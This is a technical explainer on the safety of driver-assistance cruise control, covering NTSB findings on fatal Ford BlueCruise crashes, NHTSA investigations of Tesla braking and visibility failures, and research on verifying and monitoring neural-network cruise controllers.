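NHTSA found two more frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise and two involving other Fords with a related hands-on system. It also noticed a pattern of non-crash reports in which drivers said ACC had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, and they had to brake hard or emergency braking intervened. In January 2025, the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 cars. It was still open when the NTSB reported, according to ArcaMax.

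### The NTSB's remedies and Ford's reply

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it attributed the failure to the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to probable phone use and overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors in that crash were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

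That function, Intelligent ACC, adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. Drivers can leave it off while using BlueCruise, or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. At 45 mph, the Ford in Philadelphia would have been below the ACC cut-off and within the speed range where its emergency braking had done well in tests.

The NTSB issued six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, to set suitable speed tolerances and to improve its driver monitoring. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, records of how Level 2 systems behave, and automatic notice of serious crashes to manufacturers. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum after two weeks, and of the other crash from the NTSB after a month. In the sixth recommendation, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for design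 guidelines, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle.

The NTSB's six recommendations do not include lowering Ford's detection threshold or removing the cut-off. For the most part, the NTSB would leave the trade-off between missed stopped cars and false braking unchanged and keep cars from going faster than their detection allows. This is sensible, but on a road with a 70 mph limit, like the one in San Antonio, it would help only if Ford also limited BlueCruise to speeds well below the surrounding traffic.

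A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 raises the demands on detection. It requires emergency braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB considered a car that just meets the 62 mph requirement but is travelling at 74 mph and starts braking at the same distance. It calculated that the car would still crash, but that braking would reduce the impact speed to about 39 mph and the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

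Ford's spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The company said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Its statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings. The NTSB ruled out a mechanical fault in either car but listed several "implementation deficiencies". The ACC cut-off worked as Ford intended, so it was not the kind of malfunction that ISO 26262 covers.

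### Tesla's false braking

Tesla drivers complained of the opposite error. In mid-2021 the company began removing radar from its driver assistance and relying on cameras alone. Later that year, owners of new Model 3 and Model Y cars began to report "phantom braking", in which the car braked on an open road while cruise control was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened an investigation that February, reports 354 complaints over nine months and covers an estimated 416,000 cars. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, the number of complaints had reached 758.

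NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it had received 1,182 complaints. Adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates brought the total to 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars. NHTSA had not identified any collisions. According to its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), complaints typically described the car losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

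Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of those ranges, is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², close to openpilot's braking limit. The gap to a following car would shrink by about 7 m, as in the openpilot example. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 45 m, which helps to explain why nobody crashed.

NHTSA found that Tesla's data partly matched the switch to cameras. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, so they are a poor measure of how often cars braked. The closing document contains no figures on whether the updates made the software miss more real vehicles, which would be the obvious risk if Tesla had simply raised a threshold. NHTSA also did not say in the document whether the fault lay in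 a neural network or in ordinary code. It cited a low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case, and added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

Compared with the BlueCruise crashes, this record weakens the case for Ford's cut-off. Thousands of false brakings by ACC led to no known crash, while two missed obstacles led to three deaths. ACC brakes fairly gently and the driver can override it, so more false alarms are acceptable than in emergency braking, which brakes much harder. However, nobody outside Ford knows how often its cars would brake falsely without the cut-off, and the number could be far higher than Tesla's.

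### Degraded cameras

A detector can give the same "no vehicle ahead" output when the road is empty and when low sun blinds its camera. Tesla therefore added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. It is related to the monitors for out-of-distribution inputs, although a blinded camera is a narrower problem than an unfamiliar scene.

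On 18 March 2026 NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002 into whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised Level 2 system, detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and began with nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants, which would include dust or fog. The software either did not detect that visibility was poor or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

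A warning has to come early to be useful. At 30 m/s, the driver in the openpilot example had to notice a stopped car at least 101 m away, or about 3.4 seconds away at that speed. Glare that affects the camera may also affect the driver, who would then need more time. But warning whenever the sun is low would produce many needless alerts, so the degradation detector's threshold has to balance these against missed warnings.

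Tesla started work on an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not yet know which cars had received it. The agency also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have caused crashes to be under-reported, and it is examining six more recent incidents. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. When the agency opened its analysis, it had not concluded that the system was defective.

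### Does an attentive driver cover the gap?

Ford and Tesla both rely on the driver to correct the software's errors. This worked well for Tesla's false braking. The NTSB's findings suggest that it can also work for missed vehicles if the driver is attentive. The agency concluded that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to notice the stopped cars and start an evasive manoeuvre. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the Honda, as the motorist ahead did.

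The evidence that drivers stay attentive is much less favourable. The San Antonio driver looked at the centre screen for about four of the last five seconds before the crash. BlueCruise's monitoring system alerts drivers after they look away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. Because he glanced at the road three times, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The Philadelphia driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver do the same in a similar car, the camera system consistently recorded a gaze at the windscreen. Ford also did not design the system to detect drunkenness.

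Stricter monitoring is possible. For its top ratings, Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, expects an alert after three seconds of looking away, and also counts repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. A driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset that count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system built to this standard should have warned him about his repeated glances. But he had already received two alerts in that half-minute, the second eight seconds before the crash, and had gone back to looking at the screen.

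Many drivers rely too heavily on Level 2 systems. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers using these systems did other things more often, or looked away for longer, than when driving manually. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving. In an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

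People are also worse at detecting rare hazards. In laboratory experiments that the NTSB describes, people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, most viewers needed less than half a second to detect it. When only 1% of clips did, participants missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022). Stopped cars on a flowing motorway are much rarer than that. Their rarity makes most of a detector's alarms false and also leaves the supervising driver unprepared for a stopped car that the detector misses.

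Cicchino (2024), at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems to similar cars with only warnings and emergency braking, and found no lower crash rate. Driver supervision may therefore not reliably make up for the systems' limitations. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

The NTSB prefers designs that keep the driver involved over designs that only issue warnings. It cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on steering shared between the driver and the software. The car holds its lane less precisely, and the driver feels this through the wheel and becomes more attentive. This requires the driver's hands to be on the wheel, so it doesn't work in a hands-free mode like BlueCruise's.

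## Proving that a neural cruise controller keeps its distance

A supervising driver is a poor safeguard against rare errors, so it would help to know in advance that a system cannot make a given error. Researchers can prove this for one small part of ACC, the control step. They use a network for that step alone, which has so few inputs that a computer can verify the network's behaviour for every value in a range.

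### The benchmark

Most of these proofs concern one simulated problem, based on the MathWorks ACC example, in which a neural network replaces the hand-written controller. A few equations represent the two cars, and the distance and speeds come directly from the simulation, as if from a perfect radar.

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers and adds the results to a constant. It then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. The network has roughly 1,800 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the 250,000 in NVIDIA's steering network.

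The network takes the five inputs of the MathWorks design, including the gap and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The car holds each command until the next one.

Each car obeys three equations of motion:

rate of change of position = speed

rate of change of speed = acceleration

rate of change of acceleration = −2 × acceleration + 2 × command − μ × speed²

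The third equation makes the car respond with a lag. After a new command, the acceleration moves about 63% of the way to its new value in the first half second. The last term represents friction or air drag. With μ = 0.0001, it lowers the acceleration by only 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s. Without this term the equations are linear, which makes them much easier to analyse.

The network has to maintain a safe distance, which the benchmark defines with the MathWorks gap rule:

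gap ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × own speed

At the start, the following car travels at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 m behind the lead car, which travels at 24 to 30 m/s. The lead car's driver then brakes with a command of −5 m/s². Tran and colleagues divide the lead car's speed range into six intervals of 1 m/s and check whether the condition holds for the next five seconds, or 50 commands, from every starting state in these ranges.

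The rule initially requires a gap of 52 to 52.7 m, so the follower has at least 6.3 m to spare. When the follower brakes, the gap closes more slowly, and the required gap falls by 1.4 m for every 1 m/s of lost speed.

### Following a whole set of states

A simulation begins with one exact combination of positions and speeds. A thousand simulations check a thousand combinations and leave out infinitely many others. Reachability analysis calculates with the whole set at once, in a loop that Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, describe:

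1. Take the set of all states the two cars could be in now, and work out which inputs the network could receive.
2. Pass this set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a set that contains every command the network could output.
3. Pass the states and commands through the equations of motion up to the next command, to get a set that contains every state the cars could reach.
4. Check whether any of these states breaks the safe distance, then start again from the new set.

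Step 2 is difficult because the ReLU rule bends at zero. If a neuron's sum is positive for every state in the set, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and if the sum is always negative, the neuron outputs zero. If the sum can be either, an exact analysis has to split the set in two and follow both parts. With 100 neurons and 50 rounds, the number of parts can grow very quickly.

Most tools therefore use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all the parts and also some states the cars can never reach. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the real system can't reach any, and the proof is complete. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the cars may be unable to reach any of them.

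### Why the sets grow

A simplified controller shows how the extra states accumulate. Suppose it brings the car back to 30 m/s by commanding an acceleration of −0.5 × (speed − 30), and the car responds without lag. If the speed starts between 30 and 30.5 m/s, any speed above 30 falls towards 30, and after 0.1 seconds the true range is 30 to 30.475 m/s.

The simplest kind of analysis stores speeds from 30 to 30.5 m/s and accelerations from −0.25 to 0 m/s² as two separate ranges, and does not record which acceleration belongs to which speed. It therefore has to include a car that brakes at 30 m/s and a car that does not brake at 30.5 m/s, although the controller would never produce either case. The calculated speed range widens to 29.975 to 30.5 m/s.

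The error compounds with every step. After 50 steps, the true range is 0.04 m/s wide, while the calculated range is 5.7 m/s wide. In the benchmark, that much uncertainty about the follower's speed would change the required gap by 8 m, which is more than the 6.3 m margin, so the analysis would fail even though the controller works.

The same thing happens with real tools. In a 2026 competition, one tool could not verify a network that docks a spacecraft. Simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set "explodes over time" (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

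Better tools preserve the link between states and commands. NNV, built by Tran and colleagues, does this with "star sets", which describe states and commands with the same underlying variables. Its fast mode still loses some precision because it merges all the parts into one simpler set after every step.

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), a method for systems that move in discrete time steps, keeps these links over several steps. It also replaces each curved function with straight lines above and below it. Between 29 and 31 m/s, for example, the speed² in the drag term is never below 60 × speed − 900 or above 60 × speed − 899. Everything is then linear apart from the bends in the ReLU neurons, so standard optimisation software can search for a violation.

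An analyst can also divide the starting set into smaller cells and treat each one separately. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. The benchmark has six variables (position, speed and acceleration for each car), and dividing the range of each into ten gives a million cells.

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, tried to save time by analysing a smaller network. They replaced a controller that had five layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of five, and calculated that the two networks' commands never differ by more than 1.02. They analysed the small network and widened its range of commands to allow for this difference. The computing time for 300 steps fell from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds.

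However, the published method wrongly widens the range by only half of the maximum difference on each side. If the small network outputs 0 and the original outputs −1, the widened range of −0.51 to 0.51 does not contain the original command. In Xiang and Shao's example, the sets for the small network did enclose those for the original, so their conclusion may well be correct. But the faster calculation is not a proof unless someone repeats it with the full difference, which would make the sets larger.

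### What NNV found in 2020

With the linear equations, NNV proved that the network keeps the safe distance if the lead car starts at 27 to 30 m/s, but found violations in the three ranges between 24 and 27 m/s. With the drag term included, it found violations in all six ranges. Each linear analysis took between 9 and 20 seconds, and each nonlinear one took about five to six minutes.

An overlap in an over-approximation does not prove that the controller can break the safe distance, so when NNV found one, it ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points. It reported "unsafe" if at least one simulation broke the safe distance, and "unknown" otherwise. All nine negative results are "unsafe", so by this rule each rests on a counterexample in the simulated system. Simulations of nonlinear systems contain small numerical errors, so CORA's developers, who work on another verification tool, confirm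 each violating run with reachability analysis.

These counterexamples are not necessarily collisions. Suppose the follower starts from the least favourable position, with the lead car at 24 m/s, and brakes at a constant 4.5 m/s². After five seconds it is 3 m closer than the condition allows, but still 21 m behind a lead car that has almost stopped. It is then travelling at 10 m/s and needs only another 12 m to stop.

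The limit of 27 m/s depends on the scenario as well as on the network. The equations of motion determine how hard any controller has to brake to keep the safe distance for five seconds. From the least favourable position, it must brake at 2.9 m/s² if the lead car starts at 30 m/s, 3.8 m/s² at 27 m/s and 4.7 m/s² at 24 m/s. ISO 15622, the ACC standard that comma.ai cites, allows an average deceleration of only 3.5 m/s². An ACC that met the standard would therefore fail at 27 m/s, whether it used a network or ordinary code, so the network that passed at that speed must have braked harder than the standard permits.

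The effect of drag is harder to explain. It slows both cars, and over five seconds it would change either car's position by only about half a metre. Tran and colleagues call the result surprising and attribute it to the network having been trained on the linear model. They warn that, for the same reason, networks trained in simulation may not work in real systems. Either the network had almost no margin in the linear case, or it amplified the small difference, or the two analyses differed in something besides drag. In the last case, the result would not support the warning.

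### Faster proofs of an easier problem

Later results look much better. ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, includes an ACC benchmark with the same nonlinear equations and a network of the same size. In 2025 all five participating tools proved the system safe, and the slowest, NNV, took 27 seconds (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

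In 2026 NNV did not take part, and the other four succeeded again. The tool immrax took 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. However, immrax models the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so it solves a slightly different problem.

These proofs do not overturn the 2020 result, because the starting conditions are much easier. The same is true of an earlier proof by Xiang and colleagues for a smaller network, which has two layers of 20 neurons and uses a smooth curve called tanh instead of ReLU. The last column of this table follows from the equations of motion, for the least favourable start in each case:

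| Problem | Lead car's command | Starting gap | Gap required at the start | Gap after 5 s if the follower holds its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, 2020, lead car at 29–30 m/s | −5 m/s² | 59–62 m | 52–53 m | about 0 m |
| Tanh network, 2020 | −2 m/s² | 83–86 m | 52 m | about 58 m |
| ARCH-COMP, 2025 and 2026 | −2 m/s² | 79–100 m | 52 m | about 67 m |

In the competition, the lead car starts about 2 m/s faster than the follower and brakes gently. A follower that held its speed would still have 15 m more space than it needs after five seconds. To fail, the network would have to accelerate the follower at about 0.9 m/s² throughout, while the car ahead slows down. The proof rules this out but does not show that the network brakes when it has to.

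The benchmark is still useful for comparing the tools, since they all handle the same network and equations. Sasaki and colleagues introduce it as a check for collisions, although the formal condition is that the follower keeps a safe distance. The competition has not returned to the harder starting conditions of 2020, in which the follower has to brake.

Another benchmark in the competition suggests that developers can make their networks easier to verify. It contains two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained on individual states, and the second on whole sets of states so that small changes in its input would have less effect. In 2026, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

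### A guarantee without a time limit

All these proofs cover only a few seconds of driving, and a car that meets the safe-distance condition at the end of that time may still be in danger. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s, 45 m behind a car at 5 m/s, exactly meets the condition. But it is closing at 20 m/s and has to brake at 4.4 m/s² or more to avoid a crash, even if the lead car slows no further.

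Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that the safety of an ACC system must not depend on how long the trip lasts. They first define a set of permitted actions and prove, without reference to the network, that a car whose controller takes only these actions will never hit the car ahead. They then check whether the network stays within the set.

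The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a program makes decisions at intervals while physical quantities change continuously. The logic can express that a condition holds after every possible run, however many times the control loop repeats. Proving this requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves.

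For ACC, a suitable invariant follows from the braking part of the stopping-distance formula, with the closing speed in place of the car's own speed. If the lead car keeps a constant speed and the follower brakes, the gap shrinks by closing speed² ÷ (2 × braking) before the follower stops closing. The gap must be at least that large, which gives:

2 × braking × gap ≥ closing speed²

A car closing on the car ahead at 10 m/s, and able to brake at 5 m/s² relative to it, needs a gap of 10 m. At exactly 10 m the bumpers would just touch, so a strict proof requires slightly more.

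Full braking preserves this condition. The left side falls at a rate of 2 × braking × closing speed, because the gap shrinks at the closing speed. The right side falls at the same rate, because braking reduces the closing speed. The difference between the two sides stays constant, so a car that satisfies the condition when it starts braking satisfies it until it stops closing the gap.

The controller may take other actions only if the condition will still hold when it makes its next decision. If that is 0.1 seconds later, a car closing at a steady 10 m/s gets 1 m closer before it can react, so it needs a gap of 11 m. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, it needs 11.4 m. At 11.2 m, the controller may hold the car's speed but may not accelerate that hard, and below 11 m it has to brake.

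The remaining check concerns only the network, which must output a permitted acceleration for every gap and closing speed that satisfy the invariant. If it does, each action leaves the car in a state where the same guarantee applies to the next action, however long the trip. The analysis covers a single decision, so errors cannot build up over 50 steps as they do in reachability analysis.

The drawback is that the network must be right everywhere within the invariant, even in situations that may never occur on the road. Near the limit, only full braking is permitted, so a network that brakes at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5 fails the check.

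The conditions also contain squared terms, but fast tools for analysing networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed a procedure called Mosaic that splits the problem into linear ones and uses exact reasoning where a linear approximation is too coarse. They demonstrated it on ACC, aircraft collision avoidance and steering. If a network fails, Mosaic can map all the regions in which the network leaves the permitted set. Developers can use this map to retrain the network or decide when a fallback controller should take over.

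The proof assumes that the lead car keeps a constant speed, which is a serious restriction. It covers a stationary lead car but not the benchmark's scenario, in which the lead car brakes. If the lead car brakes at 5 m/s², the follower would have to brake at 10 m/s² to achieve a relative deceleration of 5 m/s². A different invariant that accounts for both cars' stopping distances could handle this case.

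In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) allowed the lead car to brake unpredictably at up to 4 m/s². Their controller uses several driving modes, each with a simple formula, and rules for switching between them, rather than a neural network. The modes, formulas and rules were all learned from recordings of human drivers.

Reachability analysis showed that this controller could crash. One formula learned from the recordings produces less than 2 m/s² of braking even when the car is closing at 33 m/s, although 4 m/s² is available. Lin and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that applies the brakes whenever the gap falls below a set time, such as two seconds, and could prove that the controller with this rule avoids collisions. However, the proof covers only lead cars driving at least 22 m/s in the motorway scenario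 and at least 3 m/s in the urban one, so it excludes a car standing in the lane, as in the Ford crashes.

### What the proofs assume

A proof about a simulated car applies to a real one only as far as the equations match the real car's behaviour. The invariant above treats braking as immediate. With the benchmark's half-second lag, the car that needed 10 m to stop closing on the car ahead needs 14.4 m, so it would hit that car despite satisfying the condition. Neither model includes wet roads, slopes or worn brakes. Developers can allow for these by assuming weaker braking and a longer delay, but the proof then requires larger gaps, and someone has to confirm by measurement that the assumptions cover the real car.

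Network size also limits these proofs. Sasaki and colleagues note that no network in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can, in the worst case, take exponentially longer as neurons are added. The proofs therefore suit small networks that only handle control, not the large networks that turn camera images into a driving plan.

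Most importantly, the proofs take the distance and relative speed as given. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford was travelling at 32.4 m/s when the stationary Hyundai first appeared in its log, 15 m ahead. With relative braking of 5 m/s², the invariant requires about 105 m at that speed. A formally verified controller could not have prevented the crash, because the proof applies only to a car that satisfies the invariant when it first detects the obstacle.

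Tools can analyse some large image networks in isolation, and Tran and colleagues report that NNV can handle networks with more than 100 million parameters. But this analysis checks only whether small changes to a particular image could change the network's output. Extending the ACC proof to the camera would require a mathematical description of every image in which a stationary car is, say, 100 m ahead, in any weather and from any angle, and nobody knows how to write one.

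## Catching a network's errors while driving: uncertainty estimates and rule-based limits

Some engineers accept that a neural network will sometimes misjudge distances from camera images, and try to limit the consequences during the drive. One way is to estimate how large the error may be and leave more room when the uncertainty is high. Another is to put a simple program between the network and the brakes and let it overrule the network.

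### Six networks, one distance

In *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024) built an ACC system in which six networks each estimate the distance to the car ahead from the same pair of camera images. The networks have different structures, borrowed from well-known image classifiers. Ordinary code then calculates the acceleration using model predictive control, the planning method that openpilot also uses.

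Each network outputs a distance and a variance, which is an estimate of its own typical squared error. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is in metres and easier to interpret. Training adjusts each network to make this score as low as possible, added up over all the training images:

log(variance) + (true distance − estimated distance)² / variance

A small variance makes the second term very large if the estimated distance is wrong, while a large variance raises the first term. The score is lowest when the variance equals the typical squared error for similar images.

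The system averages the six distances. The variance of this estimate is the average of the six variances plus the mean squared deviation of the six distances from their average. It therefore grows when the networks output large variances or when their distances differ.

### A bound on the chance of a small gap

The controller plans three seconds ahead under a chance constraint, a condition that only has to hold with a stated probability:

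probability that (gap > fixed distance + time gap × speed) > 1 − ε

The expression in brackets is the usual gap rule, and ε is the accepted risk of breaking it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the constraint turns into an ordinary inequality:

expected gap ≥ fixed distance + time gap × speed + z × standard deviation

The factor z, which converts uncertainty about the distance into extra distance, depends only on the accepted risk. It is 0.84 for a risk of 20% and 3.09 for a risk of 0.1%.

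In the following invented example, each network outputs a standard deviation of 1 m, and the average distance is the same in both columns. The fixed distance is 15 m and the time gap is zero, as in the experiment.

| | Similar estimates | Scattered estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Six distances | 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22 m | 12, 16, 19, 21, 24, 28 m |
| Average | 20 m | 20 m |
| Standard deviation now | 1.6 m | 5.3 m |
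| Standard deviation one second ahead | 2.8 m | 9.2 m |
| Expected gap required one second ahead, 20% risk | 17.4 m | 22.7 m |
| Expected gap required one second ahead, 0.1% risk | 23.7 m | 43.3 m |

With similar estimates and a 20% risk, the car may let the gap shrink from 20 m to 17.4 m over the next second. With scattered estimates, it has to widen the gap to 22.7 m. The standard deviation grows during that second because the system does not measure the closing speed directly. It calculates the speed from two successive distances, both of them uncertain. (The table assumes the same spread in both.)

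Li and colleagues call the result probabilistic safety, but they accept a 20% risk of too small a gap one second ahead, 40% at two seconds and 60% at three. When the accepted risk is above 50%, z is negative, so greater uncertainty relaxes the requirement. Three seconds ahead, an expected gap of 13.3 m would be enough with the similar estimates and 9.5 m with the scattered ones. The controller makes a new plan every half second, so the one-second requirement matters most, but even its 20% risk would be hard to justify in a safety case.

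The controller can also break the constraint, which adds a penalty in its calculation. Without this option, a car that started too close would have no permitted action. However, the probability bound does not hold while the controller is breaking the constraint. The calculation also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed.

### Results in simulation

The training data consist of 20,706 image pairs from the driving simulator CARLA. They all show the same model of black saloon, at midday in clear weather, between 1 and 25 m ahead. Beyond about 20 m, the saloon shrinks to a black pixel in the 224-pixel-wide images. The six distance estimates then diverge and the overall variance rises, as it should.

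In a separate 20-second test drive, the true distance stayed within one standard deviation of the average. If the errors followed the assumed bell curve, the true distance should fall outside that band about a third of the time. The estimated uncertainty was therefore probably too large, although 20 seconds of similar images is a small sample. Overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it, but it means the percentages in the constraint are not measured probabilities.

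For a larger test, Li and colleagues took 56 speed records from a dataset of German motorway traffic, choosing vehicles whose speed varied a lot. A lead car reproduced these speeds in CARLA, which generated simulated images. The following car started only 5 m behind and 5 m/s faster, so the cars would crash after one second if neither changed speed. It reached the required 15 m gap within four seconds, and for most of the simulated time the cars were more than four seconds from a collision. The test of recovery is useful but not extreme, since steady braking at just over 2.5 m/s² from the start would prevent a crash if the lead car held its speed.

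The required gap of 15 m is short for a motorway. At 20 m/s, the speed Li and colleagues set in one example, a car covers it in 0.75 seconds, and the MathWorks rule would give a gap of 38 m. These cameras could not resolve the car ahead at that distance. They would also detect a stationary car far too late. A car travelling at 20 m/s that reacted instantly at a distance of 25 m and braked at the controller's limit of 6 m/s² would still hit the stationary car at 10 m/s.

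To test unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues replaced the saloon with a large red fire engine and the clear midday with heavy rain at sunset, with raindrops blocking part of the camera view. The overall variance rose, and the controller slowed the car to below its set speed. This is the desired behaviour, but they describe only one run, and its images differ from the training data in almost every respect.

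### When all six are wrong together

Using networks with different structures helps only with errors that depend on the structure. All six networks were trained on the same images, apart from a random fifth held out separately for each network for checking. If those images favour a wrong rule, all six can learn it.

Suppose the networks have learned to judge distance by how wide the vehicle looks. This works for the saloon, which is always about 1.8 m wide. A motorcycle 0.8 m wide and 10 m ahead looks as wide as the saloon does at 22.5 m. All six networks could then output about 22.5 m with a small variance, and the controller would move closer to a motorcycle that was already too near. The slight shift between the left and right camera images is a better cue, but training does not force a network to use it when width gives the right answer every time.

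Each network's error has a part shared with the others and a part of its own, and comparing the networks reveals only the second part. The variances the networks output do not reveal the shared part either, because they come from the same training and reflect errors on the same kind of images. More varied training data would remove this particular mistake. Radar would reveal it, since it measures distance by the travel time of a signal and is unaffected by how wide a vehicle looks.

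Li and colleagues' networks also output a distance for every image and have no output for "no vehicle". Their experiment therefore does not cover a missed car like the one in the Philadelphia crash.

### Safety cages

Software can check the network's commands without estimating the network's uncertainty. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, by Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, describes two such checks, which a team from the University of Surrey and Jaguar Land Rover tested in 2019. These safety cages examine the traffic situation and the network's command, whereas the SMILE project used the term "safety cage" for a monitor that examines the input images.

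Here the network does the control step and handles no images. It takes in the time gap to the car ahead, the relative speed, and its own car's speed and acceleration, and outputs a single pedal value from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full accelerator). The team trained it on two hours of simulated driving to imitate a rule-based driver that kept a time gap of two seconds. During training, the lead car never braked harder than 2 m/s², and the road was always dry.

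The cages monitor two quantities:

time gap = distance / own speed

time to collision = distance / closing speed

Neither time to collision nor time gap is enough alone. When one car follows another at 10 m and both travel at 30 m/s, the distance between them is not shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite. But the time gap is a third of a second, and if the lead car brakes, a crash is almost certain. A car with a comfortable time gap can still be closing fast on the car ahead.

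Kuutti and colleagues took risk thresholds for both quantities from earlier research. They then tuned them to prevent collisions with as few needless interventions as possible, and show the result as a diagram instead of listing the values. Above a given level of risk, the cages set a minimum for the braking, and the car uses whichever command brakes harder:

final command = the lower of (network's command, cages' command)

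If the network outputs 0.1, a light press of the accelerator, and the cages require −0.4, the car brakes at −0.4. If the network already outputs −0.6, the car brakes at −0.6. The cages can therefore add braking when the network brakes too little or not at all, which openpilot's limits cannot do, but they never reduce braking that is too strong.

The main network had three layers of 50 neurons and drove well. The team also trained a deliberately poor network, with one layer of ten neurons, to give the cages errors to correct. Each arrangement drove for ten simulated hours on roads with varying grip. About once an hour, the lead car made an emergency stop at 3 to 6 m/s², braking harder than in any of the training data.

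| Controller | Collisions in 10 hours | Commands overridden | Shortest time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Small network without cages | 6 | n/a | 0 s |
| Small network with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Small network with cages, after retraining | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

The small network also drove acceptably in ordinary traffic, but when the lead car made an emergency stop, the network began to brake and then accelerated until its car crashed. The cages prevented all of these crashes with overrides that lasted 14.4 seconds in total, or 0.04% of the driving time. For the retraining, the team added the overridden situations to the training data, with the cages' commands as the correct answers. This takes less work than having a human driver label the situations, but it covers only those that the cages classified as dangerous.

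The cages made a clear difference for the small network, which had six collisions without them and none with them. The results are much weaker evidence that the cages always work, because ten hours of driving contain only about ten emergency stops. A system that crashed in one emergency out of five would still get through ten in a row about 11% of the time. The main network never triggered the cages, so its good record does not depend on them.

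### Fallbacks with a proof

Kuutti and colleagues tuned their thresholds by testing. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich instead calculate the moment at which a fallback has to take over, and prove that it is early enough. In 2017 Magdici and Althoff, in *Adaptive Cruise Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented a system that repeats these steps every 0.1 seconds:

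1. The ordinary controller, which may be any program, proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the car would be after following it for one step, and whether emergency braking from there would still avoid a crash if the car ahead braked as hard as possible.
3. If so, the car follows the command. If not, it starts an emergency braking manoeuvre that the monitor has already found to be safe.

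The invariant in this proof is that the car always has a safe emergency manoeuvre available, and the system does not start without one. Unlike Teuber and colleagues' ACC proof, which requires the lead car to drive at constant speed, this proof holds for any braking by the lead car up to an assumed maximum.

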